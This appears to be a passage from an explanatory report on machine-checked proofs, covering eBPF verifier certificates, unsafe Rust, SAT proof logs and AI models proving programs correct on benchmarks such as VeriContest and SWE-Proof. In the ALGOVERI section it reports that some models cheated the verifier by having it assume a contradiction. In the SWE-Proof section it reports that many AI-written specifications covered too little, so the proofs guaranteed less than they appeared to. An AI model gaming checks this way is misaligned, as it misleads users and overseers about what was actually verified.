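A 2021 talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference proposed returning to Necula's idea, with applications supplying machine-checkable proofs and the kernel only checking them. Sun's system, presented in *Prove It to the Kernel* (SOSP 2025), uses such proofs only when the verifier reaches an operation that it can't show to be safe. The verifier then writes out the exact condition that must be proved. A solver outside the kernel proves it, and the kernel checks the proof and resumes verification. In the example with −136, the solver proves that no program run can reach the faulty instruction.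 The proof for this nine-instruction program has 715 steps and takes up 17,244 bytes.

With this addition, the verifier accepted 403 of 512 programs (79%) that it had previously rejected. Proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the kernel checked the largest in about three seconds. Nobody has to trust the solver, which has more than 500,000 lines of code, but the trusted base now includes the checker's roughly 5,000 lines as well as the existing verifier.

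The 79% figure depends on how Sun assembled the collection. Sun told a kernel developer that it had 1,588 files before deduplication, and that some were compiled from the same source code with different settings. The remaining 512 are those that led the verifier through different analyses, so a few programs with many variants could strongly affect the percentage.

Better analysis inside the verifier can also recover wrongly rejected programs without any certificate. The verifier keeps two records for each number, its possible bits and its possible range. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* describes a quick test for whether the two contradict each other. For example, if the bits show that a number is even and the range leaves only 5, no run of the program can reach that point. The 2026 paper reports that with this test, the verifier accepted all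 five of the wrongly rejected safe programs tried. The verdicts stayed the same on 5,563 other configurations, including 1,514 programs that the verifier is supposed to reject.

Fink is working on a more complete change, in which a certificate would supply the invariants for a whole program. The kernel would check these using a fixed set of reasoning steps, without any search. A small set keeps the checker simple and limits its work, but some safe programs may need steps that the set lacks. The prototype so far handles only a subset of eBPF. In *VEP*, by Wu, Feng and colleagues, programmers instead write annotations, which tools use to produce proofs for a small checker. Jia and colleagues remove the verifier. Their system, Rex, accepts only programs in the checked part of Rust and adds run-time checks, for instance to stop a program that runs too long. They found no loss of speed, but users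 must trust the whole Rust compiler.

AI systems face the same rejections. Zheng and colleagues gave three open-weight models 75 faulty eBPF programs to repair. On its first attempt, Qwen3.6 27B repaired 22 when given the verifier's error log and 38 when given a report that identified where the program had lost the required proof. GLM 5.2 improved from 28 to 38. The verifier and the tasks were the same in both conditions, so part of the loss came from poor error messages, though stronger models might need less help.

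### What Rust programmers mark as unsafe

Rust offers a way to see how much code a checker can't handle in practice. Its compiler guarantees memory safety for most code, but programmers can mark a block `unsafe` to do a few things the compiler can't check, such as following a raw memory address. They are then responsible for the result.

About 4% of Android's roughly five million lines of Rust are in `unsafe` blocks, which the compiler does not fully check, according to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025). Vander Stoep, who works on Android security at Google, considers a ban on these blocks unworkable because an operating system has to control hardware and call code in other languages.

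The share of packages that use `unsafe` is higher than the share of lines that do. The Rust Foundation's *Unsafe Rust in the Wild* counted about 127,000 public packages with significant code in May 2024. Of these, 24,362 (19%) used `unsafe` at least once, and 34% directly called another package that did, according to a Slashdot post quoting the foundation. Most uses were calls to existing software in languages such as C. *Targeted Fuzzing for Unsafe Rust Code* (2025) cites an earlier survey that found 21%, so the share seems to have changed little. It also cites a finding that 90% of projects with unsafe code have fewer than ten `unsafe` blocks.

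The 4% and 19% figures don't measure how much coverage a ban would lose. The loss would be smaller if programmers rewrote some blocks in checked Rust, though the results might be slower. But checked code often depends on unchecked code. Rust's standard library, which nearly all Rust programs use, contains unsafe blocks, so a strict ban would stop almost all of them. Rust's designers avoided this by letting a small amount of unchecked code into the trusted base, where people review it.

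This compromise seems to have worked well for Android. Vander Stoep estimates 0.2 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines of Rust, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's older C and C++ code. At the older code's rate, the 200,000 lines in unsafe blocks would have contained about 200 vulnerabilities. Google had found one, before release. More may be found as the code ages, but a few more would barely narrow the gap. Google's developers also withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes, and spent 25% less time reviewing Rust. The checks appear to have saved labour here, although developers chose which projects to write in Rust, so other differences between the projects may have contributed.

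Unchecked code has caused faults in other packages. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) used an AI agent to audit 19 packages, including some that connect Rust to C software such as the Lua interpreter. The audits found undefined behaviour, where the language no longer guarantees anything about what the program does. Nine of the confirmed faults, in five packages, broke Rust's rules on when two parts of a program may use the same memory, in programs that also ran C code. Even when the compiler checks a caller correctly, the program can fail because unchecked code beneath the caller breaks the rules that check relies on.

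Certificates might eventually cover part of this code. An unsafe function is safe to call only under certain conditions, for example that an address points to live memory. *Annotating and Auditing the Safety Properties of Unsafe Rust* (2025) proposes a small set of labels for such conditions. The labels can express what 96.1% of the 516 public unsafe functions in the standard library require. The requirements of the other 3.9% depend on the state of the whole system or on another function being correct. A checker would still have to verify that callers meet these conditions, which it can do only once they are stated.

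### Solvers that must justify their answers

Some programs have to prove every answer they give. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues call these certifying algorithms, and the two-colouring program described earlier is one. Another finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Suppose it returns 23 for 391 and 299. Anyone can confirm by division that 23 divides both, but a larger number might too. If the program also returns the multipliers −3 and 4, the user can check that −3 × 391 + 4 × 299 = 23. Any number that divides both 391 and 299 must also divide 23, so it can't be larger than 23. Euclid's method produces the multipliers with little extra work.

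Mehlhorn and Näher, who co-wrote the paper, came to this approach through a mistake in LEDA, their software library. Its test for whether a network can be drawn on paper without crossing links gave a wrong "no". Later versions supported each "yes" with a drawing plan and each "no" with a part of the network that makes such a drawing impossible.

For some problems, producing a witness was slow until somebody found a better method. One example is deciding whether a network stays connected after the removal of any two points. In 1973, Hopcroft and Tarjan published a method whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. The best methods that also produced a witness took time proportional to the square of the number of points until 2013, when Schmidt published one whose running time grows at the same rate as that of the 1973 method.

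#### Proofs from SAT solvers

SAT solvers handle problems like the puzzle about x and y above, often with millions of demands. To log a proof, a solver writes down each new demand it derives, and a checker later confirms that adding it was legitimate. The usual format for these logs is DRAT.

Writing the log usually takes little extra computation, but checking it can take longer than solving the problem. In the early 2020s, the annual SAT Competition gave solvers 5,000 seconds per problem and checkers 40,000. Logs can also be very large. In 2016 Heule, Kullmann and Marek used a SAT solver to show that however the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 are coloured red or blue, three numbers of the same colour will satisfy a² + b² = c². Their proof took up about 200 terabytes.

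The requirement also excluded some ways of reasoning. The competition's main track has demanded proofs of unsatisfiability for about a decade, and entrants had to switch off techniques that they could not log efficiently. Three were especially awkward:

- **Parity reasoning** uses facts such as "an odd number of these ten variables are true". As an equation, this is one line. As a list of demands of the kind that SAT solvers accept, it takes 2⁹ = 512 lines, and combining two such facts takes many more.
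- **Counting** shows at once that four pigeons can't each have one of three holes to themselves. Every pigeon needs a hole, which makes at least four occupied places, and no hole takes more than one, which makes at most three. Haken proved in 1985 that in resolution, the basic proof system behind SAT solvers, the shortest proof of this fact grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. DRAT allows short proofs because it can introduce new variables, but the solver then has to translate its counting into that form.
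- **Symmetry breaking** removes duplicate work. If the pigeons are interchangeable, a solver may assume that the first pigeon takes the first hole. That assumption does not follow from the original demands, so a checker needs some other reason to accept it.

The competition's parallel track did not require proofs, but its solvers ran on many processors at once, so comparing results across the two tracks does not isolate how the proof requirement affected performance.

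All three techniques became much easier to log in a format that uses inequalities instead of simple lists of alternatives. The pigeon proof then involves little more than adding up the inequalities. In 2022, Bogaerts, Gocht, McCreesh and Nordström showed how to log general symmetry breaking in this format, and the SAT Competition accepted such proofs the following year. The solvers' reasoning had always been valid, but it was unusable in the main track because the older format could express it only at great length.

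Sun's kernel checker has 50 rules, though in theory two would be enough to express any proof it needs. The others make the proofs shorter. Each additional rule enlarges the trusted base a little, but Sun argues that the rules are independent, so a reviewer can examine them one at a time.

#### Integer programming

Integer programming solvers find the best whole-number solution to a set of constraints, for example when an airline schedules its crews. They normally work with rounded decimals, and a small rounding error can make a wrong answer look optimal. A certificate has to be exact, so the solver must do at least part of its work in fractions, which is slower. In 2017 Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy published VIPR, a certificate format with a handful of rules that allow a solver to add constraints together, split a problem into cases, or round. For example, if x is a whole number and 2x ≤ 3,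 the solver can conclude that x ≤ 1.

Early exact solvers left out many of the techniques that make ordinary solvers fast. Eifler and Gleixner restored some of these techniques and added certificates. Their solver finished nearly three times as many standard test problems within two hours as the previous exact solver.

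## How much programming ability is lost when the specification is supplied?

Programming to a supplied specification is a favourable case for the rule, because the AI system doesn't have to work out what the user wants. It only has to write the program and prove that it meets the specification. Even so, requiring a proof ruled out most of the work in spring 2026. The best model wrote correct code for almost every problem in one large benchmark, but could prove only about one program in seven correct at its first attempt. By October, a newer model with more attempts had proved them all correct.

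### The gap up to spring 2026

Vericoding is the task of writing a program, with a proof that it is correct, from a supplied specification. For *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (September 2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications in three languages and asked AI systems for programs with proofs. Off-the-shelf language models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean.

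The order fits the amount of automation in each tool, but the tasks also differed between the languages. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ALGOVERI* that a task in one language might require only that a program never reads past the end of a list, while a task in another might require a fully correct result. They also think the large number of easy tasks inflated the success rates.

Zhao and colleagues therefore wrote specifications with the same meaning in all three languages for 77 textbook algorithms, such as sorting, shortest paths and balanced trees. After a failed attempt, the model received the verifier's error messages and could try again, for up to 15 rounds with Gemini 3 Flash and up to 8 with GPT-5.3 Codex.

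| Algorithms (of 77) | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash: verifier accepted | 43 | 20 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash: also passed a review | 31 | 19 | 6 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex: verifier accepted | 38 | 11 | 18 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex: also passed a review | 33 | 9 | 9 |

Dafny was still the easiest, so the choice of tool affects how much an AI system can prove. Whether Verus or Lean was harder depended on the model. In Dafny, models could usually write valid code and concentrate on the logic. In Verus they often failed to write code that the tool could parse, and in Lean they had trouble finding the right proof steps and sometimes cited lemmas that don't exist. A model can presumably write most of these algorithms as ordinary code, so most of the failures were probably coverage loss.

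For the review, another language model judged whether each accepted program used the algorithm the task had asked for. A specification for sorting requires the output to be in order and contain the same elements as the input, so slow bubble sort satisfies it as well as fast merge sort. Some models wrote a simpler algorithm than the one requested, which is a loss of quality. Others cheated, for example by telling the verifier to assume a contradiction. The drop from 43 to 31 in the first column includes both problems, and the judge may also have made mistakes.

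The hardest proofs concerned properties of a whole data structure. A red-black tree, for instance, stores items in a branching structure and colours each point red or black, so that every path from top to bottom passes the same number of black points. This keeps all the paths reasonably short. It is fairly easy to prove that one local rearrangement leaves the items in order, but much harder to prove that every path in the tree still has the same number of black points after an item is inserted.

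#### Correct code without proofs

VeriContest allows a direct comparison with ordinary programming. Xie and colleagues gave ten models 1,006 programming contest problems. In one task, the models wrote Rust code from an English description. In another, they received a correct program and its specification and had to add the proof Verus needed to accept the program. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 981 problems (97.5%) and an accepted proof for 139 (13.8%). These figures come from the latest version of the paper; an earlier version, with 946 problems, reported 92.2% and 13.95%.

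Even if all 139 proofs were for problems that GPT-5.5 could also program, the rule would have excluded 842 of its 981 correct solutions, a coverage loss of 86%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 did about as badly, with proofs for 12.5% to 13.5% of the problems. The reference solutions average 37 lines of code and 158 lines of proof, including 17 loop invariants.

Much of this loss came from allowing only one attempt. On a representative set of 200 problems, GPT-5.5 proved 10.5% on the first attempt and 20.5% within ten independent attempts. When it instead revised failed proofs using Verus's error messages, it proved 48.5% within ten rounds. The last round added only 1.5 points, so more rounds would probably have helped little.

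Having a specification also made the models worse at writing code. When GPT-5.5 received the specification along with the English description, its share of correct programs fell from 97.5% to 84.5%, and with the specification alone it fell to 77.4%. The models often copied number types that exist only in Verus specifications into the program, where they don't work. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few specifications in training. A developer could avoid some of this loss by asking for the code first and showing the specification only at the proof stage.

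### How Claude proved the whole benchmark

*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved every program in VeriContest correct. It wrote the proofs in Lean, although the benchmark's programs are in Rust and its specifications are in Verus.

One of the problems is to reverse the digits of a 32-bit whole number, so that 123 becomes 321. If the reversed number is too large for 32 bits, the answer is 0. The program repeatedly takes the last digit off the input and attaches it to the end of the result. Getting from this program to a Lean proof takes four steps:

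1. A conversion program or an AI agent rewrites the Verus specification in ordinary Rust. Here it defines the right answer with a short recursive function on whole numbers of any size and requires the program to return the same answer.
2. Modified versions of two existing tools, Charon and Aeneas, translate the program into Lean. Functions in Lean don't change values in memory, so a loop becomes a function that calls itself. An argument that the Rust program may change becomes one value that goes in and another that comes out. Arithmetic in the translated program can return an error, so the proof must also rule out crashes from numbers that grow too large.
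3. A Lean command turns the specification into a theorem. For this problem, the theorem says that for every 32-bit input, running the program and comparing its result with the right answer ends without an error.
4. A fixed series of automatic proof methods tries the theorem first. An AI agent then works on whatever they leave unproved. It has three hours and 40 official checks, and it can run Lean on drafts as often as it likes between them.

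The central part of Claude's proof for this problem is a loop invariant. On the input 123, the remaining digits and the result so far are 123 and 0, then 12 and 3, then 1 and 32, and finally 0 and 321. The specification's recursive function returns 321 for each of these pairs. Claude proved that this value stays the same on every pass, so the result is correct when no digits remain. The proof took about two minutes and three official checks, and is about 150 lines long. The benchmark's own Verus proof uses almost the same invariant, but the agents had no access to it during the run.

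The official check applies two tests from comparator, the Lean tool described earlier. The theorem and the translated program must stay the same, byte for byte, and the proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms. The axiom limit excludes `sorry`, Lean's marker for a missing proof, and shortcuts that rely on Lean's compiler. Serbanuta and colleagues rechecked every accepted proof in a clean copy of the project.

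The 1,007 problems in the paper's copy of the benchmark produced 1,325 theorems because some problems needed several. Claude proved all of them in about 35 hours, with three agents running in parallel. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the most expensive cost $5.67. Claude needed only one official check for 944 of the theorems and never more than seven. The median cost rose from $0.87 in the easiest of five difficulty classes to $2.63 in the hardest.

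When both the specification and a correct program were supplied, coverage loss on this benchmark fell to zero. Quality loss was almost zero because the agents could not change the programs. The overhead was $1,792 in total, or about $1.78 per problem.

#### What the translation adds to the trusted base

Lean's kernel checks the proofs, but it can't check that the Lean theorem means the same as the original specification, or that the Lean program behaves like the Rust one. Serbanuta and colleagues checked both. For 658 of the 1,007 specifications, they ran the new version on the benchmark's test cases, and it accepted every correct output and rejected every incorrect one. An AI agent reviewed the other 349 against the originals. However, for two groups totaling 178 specifications, the researchers describe reviewing only a sample of 40. They found no specification that was wrong or too weak.

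They also ran the translated programs for 105 problems on 19,555 test cases, and the outputs always matched those of the Rust programs. For most of the other problems, the result depends on the translation tools working correctly. The matching outputs are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence than the proofs.

### Why 13.8% and 100% are not directly comparable

GPT-5.5's 13.8% and Claude's 100% come from different models, different proof languages and very different numbers of attempts. Claude's agents also had tools, worked examples and English descriptions of the problems, and they could consult proofs they had already completed for other problems.

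Serbanuta and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5.5 on the benchmark's original Verus task, using the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. The model had up to ten rounds and none of the additional tools.

| Model and verifier | Problems | Proved at first check | Proved after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Verus | 200, representative | 10.5% | 48.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Verus | 50, longest proofs | 36% | 98% |
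| Claude Opus 5.5, Lean | all (1,325 theorems) | 71% | 100% |

The Verus rows show that changing to Lean was not essential. With the same verifier and about the same number of rounds, the newer model proved 49 of 50 problems, even though they were probably harder than average. The error messages also mattered a lot, since Claude proved only 18 of the 50 at its first attempt. The 71% in Lean is not directly comparable to that first-attempt result, because the agents had usually tested drafts before asking for an official check.

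Claude may also have seen the Verus proofs in training, since they have been public since May 2026, before the release of Opus 5.5. No Lean proofs of these theorems existed before the October run, so Claude could not have copied one. It might have remembered a useful invariant from a Verus proof, but it would still have had to construct the Lean proof around it. Memory is therefore unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

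#### Cheaper models

The result doesn't require one of the most expensive models. Serbanuta and colleagues gave nine models the same ten theorems at five levels of reasoning effort. Seven of the nine proved all ten at medium effort or above. GPT-6.1 Sol proved all ten at every level for about $0.40 per proof, while Claude Fable 5.1 cost between $3.59 and $7.97. The older Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none of the theorems it tried, which suggests that this ability is recent in small models.

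Ten theorems is a small sample, so the researchers also tried cheap models on harder work. Claude Sonnet 5.5, at its lowest effort setting, proved all 50 of the theorems that had taken Opus longest. In another run, GPT-6 Luna tried every theorem in the benchmark first and proved 1,146. Opus then proved the remaining 179. The recorded cost was $643, about a third of what Opus had cost alone, although the costs of some Luna sessions were not recorded.

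A low effort setting can also make a model look less capable than it is. Claude Haiku 5.5 attempted the ten theorems that had cost the most in the combined run. At low effort it gave up on each within about two minutes, but at its two highest settings it proved all ten. An evaluator who tested only the low setting would have reported a 100% coverage loss on these theorems.

### Problems that the benchmarks leave out

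A benchmark with reference proofs can include only problems whose solutions have been proved correct. When Xie and colleagues assembled VeriContest, they left out problems that needed floating-point numbers, which computers use for decimals, or complex data structures such as priority queues and search trees, because these problems fell outside the part of Rust that Verus supports. If an AI agent couldn't verify a solution within 20 minutes, a human expert helped or took over. If another 20 minutes weren't enough, the team discarded the problem. The team also avoided the hardest contest problems, partly because proving their solutions correct might not have been feasible.

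As a result, the 100% measures only whether an AI system can find proofs that are already known to be feasible. The loss across all contest problems must be larger. Suppose a model can write correct programs for 1,200 problems, and the filters remove 200 because the verifier can't handle them. If the model proves the remaining 1,000, the measured loss is zero, but the coverage loss on the original 1,200 is 17%.

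Serbanuta and colleagues rewrote parts of 27 problems to solve further difficulties with the translation into Lean. Without these changes, the coverage loss would have been 27 of 1,007 problems, or 2.7%.

| What the tools could not handle | Problems | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Text characters | 17 | Numeric codes for the characters |
| Lists of pairs | 5 | Two lists of equal length |
| Standard hash tables | 2 | Ordinary lists |
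| A loop with an early exit, or a floating-point square root | 2 | A different loop, or a whole-number square root |
| A construction used in a specification | 1 | An equivalent definition |

Most of these changes do no harm. The 17 text problems, for instance, allow only basic English characters, so the numeric codes lose nothing. The programs that use ordinary lists instead of hash tables give the same answers but are probably slower on large inputs, which is a small loss of quality. Searching a list takes longer as the list grows, whereas a hash table finds an entry in roughly the same time however many it holds.

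An AI system can write missing data structures itself and prove them correct, so their absence is not a permanent obstacle. Zhao and colleagues set tasks that include heaps and red-black trees. Models did poorly on the more advanced structures in early 2026, but those results predate Opus 5.5.

Floating-point numbers make the specification itself harder to write. In the usual 64-bit format, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, so if a specification requires the exact sum of a list, even a sensible program will violate it. The specification has to set a limit on rounding error instead, and the prover has to show that the total error from thousands of operations stays within that limit. Scientific and engineering software uses floating-point numbers constantly, so a benchmark without them is weak evidence of how much programming ability is lost in those fields.

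Contest programs are also much smaller than most software, and the longest in VeriContest has 334 lines. Serbanuta and colleagues verify blockchain software for customers, and they don't yet know how far their result applies to that work, where nobody has written the specifications in advance.

### Proofs that existing libraries do not crash

Another way to test the rule is to apply it to software that people already use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, used Claude in October 2026 to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, or running software on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes.

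For each library, OSS-Fuzz has one or more entry points, small programs that pass the generated input to the library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 of these, once compiled, exit normally for every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. An assertion is a condition that a programmer writes into the code, and the program stops if the condition is false.

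The property holds in a mathematical model of a computer with a RISC-V processor, the relevant behaviour of Linux and a fixed amount of memory. The program runs as a single thread, and its file contains all the code it needs. Claude wrote the proofs in Rocq, whose kernel checked them against the compiled program, so the compiler does not have to be trusted. If the compiler made a mistake that could cause a crash, the property would be false and could not be proved.

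Such a proof covers far more than fuzzing ever could, since there are more than 2⁵⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs under 64 MB. Anthropic and Theorem also avoided most of the work of writing specifications because the fuzz tests already defined what should never happen.

But this specification is far from faithful, since an image reader that returned a black rectangle for every photograph would probably satisfy it. The result therefore shows that Claude can prove a simple property of large, complicated programs, but not that it could prove the libraries fully correct, even if given the specifications.

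The figure of 239 is not a success rate either. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing some of the finished proofs, along with specifications for entry points that Claude could not prove. The coverage loss depends on how many entry points Claude could not prove. Anthropic notes that Claude also had to fix bugs in some of the libraries before a proof was possible, including bugs that had gone undetected for years. In those cases the rule blocked faulty software, so the rejection was a gain.

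#### From the model to real computers

Most computers that run these libraries have x86 or ARM processors, not RISC-V ones. Compiling the same source code for another processor produces different machine code, which the proof does not automatically cover. Someone would have to repeat the work with a model of that processor.

*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about the complete run of a Linux program on an x86 processor, including the standard C library built into the program. Leip notes that x86 instructions are considerably harder to model than RISC-V ones but much more common in practice. The project combines frontier AI models with guidance from human experts.

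Google DeepMind has proved much stronger properties than the absence of crashes for code running on ARM processors. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to verify libsignal, the code behind the encrypted messaging app Signal. One of the properties is forward secrecy, which means someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read earlier messages. Another, post-compromise security, concerns how the protection recovers after such a theft. The proofs apply to the existing library's unmodified machine code, so verifying it didn't make it slower or remove any features.

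The specification was a much larger job here. The proofs rely on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust. An AI agent wrote the specifications under human guidance, and other agents then produced about 6.5 million lines of proof on their own, or 250 for every trusted line. To understand what the result means, a person has to read only the trusted lines, but that is still a substantial task.

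#### Copying a program into Lean

*Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the functions of CPython, the program that runs most Python code, line by line in Lean. Claude tested each copy against the original on tens of thousands of inputs, then proved theorems about the copy. A second agent reviewed the work before it was accepted.

One of the copied functions counts the numbers in a range. Counting up from 0 in steps of 3 and stopping before 10 gives 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the function calculates this count as 1 + (10 − 1 − 0)/3 = 4. The formula is simple, but the proof also has to cover cases where numbers get too large and processor arithmetic wraps round.

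By 9 November, 4,071 functions had passed the review, making up 16% of the code that needs checking. The agents had finished 35% of Python's built-in types but only 10% of the interpreter's core and 9% of the standard library. The project is still under way, so the remaining 84% is not evidence that Claude can't prove it.

This method is easier to apply than a proof about machine code, but it gives a weaker guarantee because the theorems describe the copy, and only tests connect the copy to the C code that people run. The work also led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that could let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt memory.

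### How the cost compares with seL4 and CompCert

Before AI systems could write proofs, verifying a whole program took so much work that few teams attempted it. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a proof that its C code meets its specification. Verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). The engineers spent about ten times as long on the proof as on designing and writing the kernel, according to Langley's *We have proof automation now* (2026).

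CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the compiled program behaves like the source code. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) notes that the proof is eight times as long as the compiler.

| Project | What the proof establishes | Who wrote the proof | Length of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | The kernel meets its specification | People | 200,000 lines |
| CompCert | Compiling preserves a program's behaviour | People | 8 times the compiler |
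| OSS-Fuzz libraries | 239 entry points do not crash | Claude | 180 million lines |
| libsignal | Signal's main security properties | AI agents | 6.5 million lines |

The 180 million lines reported in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) are 900 times the length of the seL4 proof and average about 750,000 per entry point. But length is a poor measure of difficulty, because a proof about machine code has to follow many small instructions for each line of C, and Claude wasn't asked to be brief. The difference in time is more informative. According to Anthropic, the work on all 123 libraries took a few weeks, though for a much simpler property than the one proved for seL4.

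Langley explains that AI systems suit this work because the content of a proof hardly matters once the theorem is stated correctly, so nobody needs to read the proof or find it elegant. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing proofs one of the best uses of language models, since a wrong proof only means that another attempt is needed.

Langley mentions two ways the content of a proof can still matter. A complicated proof may need so much memory that the checker can't process it. And when programmers change the code, they may have to repair the proof. The seL4 team had to structure its proofs carefully to keep these repairs manageable. Langley suggests that AI systems may make such careful structuring less necessary, since they can write new proofs with little effort. For a library that changes every week, however, the work of repairing or replacing proofs recurs with each release.

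## What changes when the AI must write the specification too?

Most people who ask for a program describe what they want in ordinary English and do not supply a specification. If the AI system writes the specification, it chooses the requirements its own program must meet.

*SWE-Proof* tested this arrangement in September 2026 with 500 real software problems and Claude Opus 4.8. Requiring the model to write a specification and prove that its program met it hardly changed how many problems it solved. But about half of its specifications left out part of what the user had asked for, so many of the proofs guaranteed less than they appeared to.

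### How a bug report becomes a theorem

The problems come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. Nearly half concern Django, a framework for building websites. An AI agent receives the report and the project's code and writes a patch, or change to the code. Hidden tests then determine whether the patch solves the problem.

The researchers gave each problem a correct specification, a program that meets it and a proof. AI agents wrote all three with access to the maintainers' fix, and other agents then looked for faults in them.

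One report concerns Matplotlib, a library that draws charts. Some histograms ran off the edge of the plot because Matplotlib calculated the plot's limits from a simplified outline. Suppose the outline has the points (0, 0), (1, 5) and (2, 3). If the simplification drops (1, 5), the vertical axis stops at 3 and the chart loses its peak. The formal version has five parts:

1. **The specification.** The program must return four limits: left, right, bottom and top. Every point must lie within them, and each limit must equal the coordinate of at least one point. This is the largest-number specification again, used twice for the largest value and twice for the smallest. In the example, the limits are 0 and 2 horizontally and 0 and 5 vertically.
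2. **An axiom.** The new code calls an existing function that returns the outline's points, either simplified or complete. Verifying that function, and every function it calls in turn, would take far too much work. The axiom is an assumption that stands in for this work. It states that with simplification turned off, the function returns exactly the original points in their original order.
3. **The program and its proof.** A loop in Lean goes through the points and widens the limits where necessary. The proof uses the axiom to show that no point is missing.
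4. **The faulty version.** The old code, rewritten in Lean, must fail to verify. If it passed, the specification would be too weak to exclude the bug.
5. **The patch.** The same change in Python must pass the hidden tests.

The axiom is part of the trusted base, so if the real function sometimes dropped a point, the proof would still pass and the chart could be wrong. The researchers therefore ran the real functions on generated inputs and rejected any axiom that a result contradicted. An axiom may state less than the function guarantees, as long as the proof doesn't need the rest. It must not describe a function that the patch changes, because it could then state, without proof, that the bug was gone.

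The researchers built specifications for three verifiers: Nagini, which checks annotated Python with an SMT solver; Velvet, a small programming language inside Lean that also relies on a solver; and Lean itself. Across the 500 problems, Nagini needed 264 axioms, Velvet 80 and Lean 3. Lean needs so few because a proof can often cover every possible behaviour of the existing function, so it doesn't have to assume anything about that function.

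Two correct specifications of the same fix can differ in how much they guarantee. One Django problem has a one-line fix that makes Django clear an object's in-memory identifier after deleting the object from the database. The Velvet specification requires the program to clear the identifier and report the right number of deletions. The Nagini specification also requires the object to keep its identifier if the database refuses the deletion, so a program that cleared it anyway would violate only the Nagini specification.

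### Requiring a proof barely lowered the score

| What Claude received | What it had to submit | Nagini | Velvet | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The report | A patch | 85.0% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| The report | A patch, a specification and a proof | 84.0% | 85.4% | 84.6% |
| The report and a correct specification | A patch | 96.2% | 94.0% | 95.2% |
| The report and a correct specification | A patch and a proof | 95.0% | 94.0% | 93.6% |

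The first row is the unrestricted baseline, which used no verifier and so has the same score in every column. In the rows that require a proof, the proved program also had to match the Python patch. No proof can establish this match, because the two are in different languages, so three AI judges compared them. The judges rejected only about 0.5% of the submissions that reached them.

When Claude wrote its own specification, its test score stayed within one percentage point of the baseline, so by that measure it lost almost no coverage. But the agent used more tokens. With Nagini, it averaged 438,000 input tokens per problem, compared with 200,000 without a specification or proof.

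Writing a specification didn't help Claude solve more problems either. In about three quarters of the Nagini runs, the agent began editing the project's code before it had a verified program, so the specification may often have described a fix that the agent had already chosen.

A correct specification from outside raised the score to about 95%, but it contained information that the baseline lacked, so the gain is not a benefit of requiring proofs. Some of that information was where to make the change. In the main comparison, telling the agent only which functions and files to edit raised the score to 88.2%, and the specification added another 6.9 points on average. In four repeated runs, the locations alone raised the average to 92.3%, and the Nagini specification added only about 4 points.

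The agents could have made their task easier by weakening the supplied specifications, but they almost never did. Of the 7,079 clauses in the Nagini specifications, at most 15 were missing in any of four runs.

### Specifications that cover too little

In a separate test, Claude wrote a specification for each problem and an example program that met it, but no patch. Three AI judges then audited each specification. They could run other programs through the verifier and test the axioms on the project's real code. A specification passed if a majority of the judges accepted it on each of five criteria.

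| Result of the audit | Nagini | Velvet | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on all five criteria | 46.0% | 60.0% | 61.4% |
| Covered too little of the required behaviour | 52.2% | 38.0% | 37.2% |
| Contradicted the intended behaviour | 11.2% | 12.4% | 15.6% |

Claude had little trouble with the proofs. In each of four Nagini runs, the example program verified for at least 499 of the 500 problems. Claude's specifications were also usually correct for the functions they covered, but they often covered too few.

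Suppose a user reports that an application shows the wrong date on the screen and in exported files. An AI system could write an exact specification for the function that displays dates and prove that its program meets that specification, but leave the dates in exported files wrong. The checker would accept the proof because the specification doesn't cover exported files.

Chance also has a large effect on the results. Claude's specification passed in all four Nagini runs on 118 problems, in none on 139, and in only some on the other 243. An AI system could therefore write several specifications for each problem, but it would still need a way to tell which were faithful.

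The judges are language models, so their verdicts are less certain than a proof. Without seeing the patches or test results, they rejected 92% of the specifications from unsuccessful attempts in the main experiment and 51% of those from successful ones. This suggests that the judges were detecting real flaws in the specifications. Harder problems may explain part of the difference, since they could lead to both worse specifications and worse patches.

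### The loss that acceptance rates hide

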